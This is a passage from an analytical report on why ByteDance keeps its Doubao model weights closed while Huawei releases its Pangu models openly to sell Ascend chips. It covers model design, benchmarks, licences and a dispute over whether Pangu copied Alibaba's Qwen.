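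Zhu gave two technical reasons in December. Future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that outsiders cannot read, which would leave less to copy. Distillation also hides mistakes, because a team that adds trillions of tokens of another model's high-quality output late in training improves its model quickly but can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was good.

ByteDance has also refused to buy stakes in other companies that build general models, because it wants to put its computing power into its own models. Zhu said the next Seed model would be considerably larger. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed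 foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) described early discussions of a model with more than 5 trillion. According to 邓 and 张, Bloomberg reported in May that management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be four times what the company spent in 2025.

ByteDance's managers openly admit that they are behind. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports that Liang told employees on 6 August that the company's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones. Tan had said in June that Seed 2.1 Pro had "truly earned a seat at the table" in programming, but Liang's assessment deserves more weight because Tan was selling the model. In December, Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading American laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion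 tokens, about 17 times as many as ByteDance used for Seed-OSS.

None of these statements explains why Doubao's weights are closed. The commercial explanation is an inference from how Volcano Engine earns its money. ByteDance's ban on its own researchers using distillation as a shortcut suggests a second explanation. If ByteDance published Doubao's best model, anyone, including competitors, could download it and generate as much training data as they liked, without paying ByteDance or risking a blocked account.

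Both inferences are weaker if Doubao's models are no longer the best in China, because competitors would gain less from copying them and customers could already download something better. Employees told The Information that Seed's language models had fallen behind those of other Chinese laboratories, partly because of the distillation ban. ByteDance still kept them closed, which counts against the catch-up explanation if being behind is measured by model quality. Its continued sales also suggest that customers value things besides the model's rank, such as its price, its connection to the rest of Volcano Engine or access to Seedance on the same platform.

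### What ByteDance publishes instead

When ByteDance Seed released Seed-OSS, it promised that the series would "continue to iterate", but in December 2026 Zhu was still using the 2025 model as the example of an open release. In August, The Information described ByteDance as the only major Chinese AI company whose language models were almost all proprietary. The clearest exception since Seed-OSS is Ouro, four small experimental models that Seed researchers published in October 2025. Each model runs the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without using more memory for extra parameters. The Ouro models test this design and do not replace Doubao's models.

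ByteDance has been more open with its research and tools. In biology, it has published Protenix, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Seed has since used Protenix in its own protein design work. ByteDance's drug-discovery team also runs a separate company, Anew Labs, which has four drug programmes that have not yet reached human trials. Here too, ByteDance can give away the tool while keeping the products it hopes to sell.

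Its training framework, VeRL, has spread further. Developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts and updating the model are different kinds of work, and chips can sit idle if the two are poorly coordinated. VeRL, which ByteDance published in 2024, lets the same chips do more training. Zhu said it had become one of the main open frameworks for reinforcement learning.

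In late 2024, ByteDance also published Hyper-Connections, a change to the internal design of language models. In a standard model, each layer adds its result to a single stream of numbers passed between layers, which can become a bottleneck. Hyper-Connections replace it with several parallel streams. According to Zhu, a mixture-of-experts model with this design learned 1.8 times as fast as one without it. DeepSeek developed a variant called mHC and used it in DeepSeek V4.

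Huawei's openPangu-2.0 has benefited from both pieces of work. Its training code builds on VeRL, and its design uses a descendant of Hyper-Connections. ByteDance loses little by this, because Huawei still has to train its own model before it can compete with Doubao. Huawei could skip that step if ByteDance published Doubao's weights.

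## What does Huawei, a chip seller, gain from open Pangu models?

Anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it, and Huawei sells chips. On 30 June 2025 it published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The release also included code for running large mixture-of-experts models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder reported that the weights of Pangu 7B, a dense model with 7 billion parameters, would follow soon.

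Huawei presented the release as part of its plan to build an Ascend ecosystem, meaning the software and developers that make a chip worth buying. By September 2026 it was describing openPangu as a best-practice reference to help the industry use Ascend well, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为：openPangu-2.0预训练、SFT代码和后训练RL代码正式开源* (2026). This is what we would expect from the complement explanation, but the plan benefits Huawei only if the models help sell chips.

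### A model shaped to fit the chips

A server usually spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over several chips. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and the model uses the highest-scoring ones. In a conventional design, several of the chosen experts may be on the same chip, and the other chips then have to wait for the busiest one.

Huawei's Pangu team described its solution, grouped experts, in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The model has four shared experts and 64 specialised ones, split into eight groups of eight. For each token, the router scores the specialised experts and the model uses the highest-scoring one from each group. If each chip holds one group, every chip runs exactly one specialised expert per token. Picking eight of the 64 at random would spread them this evenly only about once in 264 tries.

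The team measured imbalance as the gap in load between the busiest and least busy chips, divided by the number of tokens. Grouping makes this zero by design. The benefit on real chips was smaller, though the largest difference in running time still fell by more than half. Grouping also limits which experts the model can use. If the two best suited to a token belong to the same group, the model can use only one of them.

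Huawei fitted the rest of the model to its hardware too. The team simulated many designs with 60 to 80 billion parameters on two Ascend products and chose one that ran fast on both. It then compared the finished model with dense models on one of those products, the Ascend 800I A2, storing each parameter in one byte.

| Model | Tokens per second per card, one request | Tokens per second per card, hundreds of requests |
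|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 14 | 1,148 |
| Dense model, 32 billion parameters | 15 | 973 |
| Dense model, 72 billion parameters | 9 | 583 |

Under heavy load, Pangu Pro MoE produced text 18% faster than the smaller dense model and almost twice as fast as the larger one. With a single request, the smaller dense model was slightly faster. Pangu Pro MoE reached 1,528 tokens per second when it predicted several tokens ahead and checked them. On the other product, the Ascend 300I Duo, it produced 201 tokens per second, or 321 with the same technique. These figures are good evidence that the model suits Ascend, but they give a buyer no reason to prefer Ascend to Nvidia, because the team ran every test on Huawei's chips.

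The model was about as good as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It scored higher on GPQA Diamond's science questions (73.7 against 68.2) and lower on the programming test LiveCodeBench (59.6 against 62.6).

### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, arguing that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six names, with "Honest AGI Community" as their only affiliation. It accuses Huawei of "upcycling", which means copying parts of a finished dense model to make the experts of a larger one, then training the result further.

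The HonestAGI team analyzed the attention layers, where a model relates tokens to one another. Each layer has four large tables of parameters, and the team calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. Both models have 48 layers, so each model has four curves of 48 points. The team rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape.

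The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The team also checked models known to be derived from others. For example, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a small Qwen model still had curves much like the original's.

The match is unusual, but it is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The curves reduce billions of parameters to 192 numbers and discard the detail that would best identify a copy. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues consider normal for models that share training methods. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later tested several fingerprinting methods on independently developed models, and one method, which it calls PDF, also gave them high similarity scores. PDF is probably HonestAGI's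 method, which Yoon and colleagues call "parameter distribution fingerprinting". If so, a high score cannot reliably distinguish a copy from an independent model.

HonestAGI also found a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code. Developers often borrow code from one another, so the notice doesn't show where the model's weights came from. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab acknowledged that it had used other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). In its statement of 5 July, the lab denied having built the model by further training another company's (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). An anonymous post attributed to a former employee then accused the Pangu team of passing off other companies' models as its own, but outsiders had no way to check the account.

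The dispute remains unresolved. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. *modelDNA* (2026) states that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. Outsiders could still examine the model, because its weights were public. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) listed it under "models of unclear origin" in a separate comparison of 25 models. Huawei could provide much better evidence by publishing copies of the model saved early in training, since a model trained from scratch starts with random weights.

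Whether the Pangu model started as a copy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B matters more for judging Huawei's honesty than its chips. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei was free to build on it if it kept the required notices. HonestAGI did not dispute that Huawei had trained the Pangu model on 13 trillion tokens, which Huawei did with about 4,000 Ascend chips. That training would be a substantial demonstration of the hardware even if the model had started as a copy.

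### openPangu-2.0

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer devices business, announced the next generation of Pangu models on 12 June 2026 and promised to publish seven components, including training code. *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (李, 2026) gives the dates and sizes.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | openPangu-2.0-Flash | 92 billion | 6 billion |
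| 31 July | openPangu-2.0-Pro, with its technical report | 505 billion | 18 billion |
| 28 September | Code for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | – | – |

智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), an account of the technical report, misprints Flash's size as 9.2 billion parameters. The download is 183 GB at two bytes per parameter, which confirms that the model has about 92 billion.

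Huawei trained the models on about 34 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as it used for Pangu Pro MoE. The first 25 trillion covered general knowledge. The next 8 trillion focused on reasoning and advanced programming, and the last 1.4 trillion included long documents and records of complex tasks. Huawei then trained separate specialists in reasoning, general questions, programming and agent work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. Finally, it used distillation to combine their skills in one model.

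Both models can handle up to 512,000 tokens at once. To reduce the computation this requires, two-thirds of Pro's attention layers process only nearby text, while the rest select the most relevant parts of the whole text. With a 128,000-token context, an Ascend chip running Pro produced 1,326 tokens per second at 20 milliseconds per token. Each user would receive 50 tokens per second at that speed, so one chip would serve about 27 people at once. Flash produced 1,846 tokens per second at 15 milliseconds per token, enough for about 28 people.

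According to Open Source For You, Huawei says it pretrained Pangu Pro entirely on its own Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia's. The hardware may still be partly foreign, because earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung in South Korea.

Yu wants Pangu to be the best model in the world, but it is still some way from that. The openPangu-2.0 technical report gives no comparisons with other companies' models, but it says the model remains clearly behind the top models on complex, real-world software engineering. This is a serious weakness in 2026, when programming is one of the main uses of models that businesses pay for.

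Huawei publishes its models under its own openPangu licence. It describes the licence as permissive in intent, but the terms are more restrictive than those of the Apache 2.0 licence that Tencent now uses for Hy4. The licence for the 2025 models reportedly forbids any use in the European Union, as Tencent's community licence did. Huawei loses few chip sales from the ban if it has few European customers for Ascend, but the ban also excludes developers who might have improved the software.

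### A strategy built on hardware

Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in a speech on 17 September 2026 that computing power is the core of the company's AI strategy and that Huawei will keep making its money on hardware. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), which carries Huawei's own account of the speech, adds that the company supports other firms that want to train their models on Ascend. 李 reported that Pangu's role is to make Huawei's own products more intelligent and therefore more competitive.

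Under this strategy, Huawei earns money when customers run any model on Ascend, so it doesn't need them to pay for Pangu or even to prefer it to DeepSeek or Qwen. Huawei also uses Pangu in its own devices, which compete with those of other phone makers. Publishing the weights could help those rivals, but they would still lack Huawei's chips and its HarmonyOS operating system, for which Huawei has tuned openPangu-2.0.

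At 505 billion parameters, Pro is much smaller than the largest Chinese models. Yu explained this by saying that much of Huawei's computing power had gone to other Chinese companies and that the amount it kept for itself was quite limited, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026). As a chip seller, Huawei has good reason to serve customers first, because it cannot sell the chips it uses for Pangu.

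A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of chips is only part of the answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Pro. The chips that trained Pangu Pro MoE can each do 256 trillion operations a second, so 4,000 of them running at 30% of that speed would finish in about four and a half months. Huawei has installed far more chips than that for customers, though experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning can use much more computing than the main training run.

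Huawei had already published a larger model, openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B. Huawei (2025) explains how to run it on four Ascend servers with 32 chips in total. Yu's other reason may therefore matter more. Yu said that because computing is expensive, Huawei cares more about response time and how much text each chip can produce. A smaller model helps with both.

### Do the releases sell chips?

Huawei's main obstacle is software. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform. To move to Huawei's Ascend chips, they have to adapt those programs to CANN, the software layer that controls the chips. Free models can reduce this work, but not eliminate it, by giving developers working examples.

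The training code released in September is probably more useful for this than the weights. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) notes that Huawei designed the code for Ascend systems. A company can use it to train a new model or adapt an existing one, and the code already handles much of the work of dividing the job among Ascend chips. Developers who use VeRL will already be familiar with part of it.

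The weights are easier to move to other companies' hardware. The developer mrexodia offers a converted version of Flash, *openPangu 2.0 Flash GGUF*, that runs on Apple computers and on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia machine. It generates about 25 tokens per second on the Spark. The conversion needed a modified version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, including new code for Nvidia's chips. Once someone has done this work, Huawei's free model also helps sell Nvidia's hardware.

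Downloads of openPangu-2.0 have been modest. By 28 September, Flash had 22,068 downloads and Pro 8,834 on the Chinese hosting site AtomGit, according to 李. 智东西 reported in July that a version of Flash in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, had 39,935 downloads in a month on the international site Hugging Face. The counts cover different sites and periods, but they suggest that many people wanted to run Flash on their own computers rather than on Ascend servers. Downloads are also a poor guide to chip sales, since one large customer may download a model once and then buy thousands of chips.

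The figures in Wang's speech are more encouraging for Huawei. It has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", each of which links many 910C chips so closely that they work like one computer. Huawei's best-known 910C system has 384 chips, so if all the supernodes are that size, they contain more than 384,000. Outsiders are now a majority of CANN's developers for the first time, at 61%, and more than 5,200 developers are active in a typical month. Wang said that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start.

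These figures show that Ascend is growing, but not that Pangu is the reason. American export controls have limited which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so many would have needed an alternative even if Huawei had never published a model. CANN is also open to outside developers independently of Pangu, and they may join to run other companies' models.

#### Rivals' models on Ascend

Popular open models from other companies probably do more for Ascend sales than Pangu does. Businesses buy chips to run the models they want, and Pangu is not among the leaders in programming. Huawei also pays nothing to train DeepSeek or Qwen. It only has to make them run well on its chips, which is much cheaper than training a competing model.

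The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend to run models. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. It is also where Huawei most needs a convincing example, and Pangu can help provide one because it was trained on Ascend.

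Pangu may also make it easier to run rivals' models on Ascend. For openPangu-2.0, Huawei's engineers wrote special code to speed up mHC, DeepSeek's variant of Hyper-Connections, on Ascend, and Yu promised to publish the low-level training code along with the models. Developers who want to run or train a DeepSeek-style model on Ascend could reuse parts of this code without using Pangu itself.
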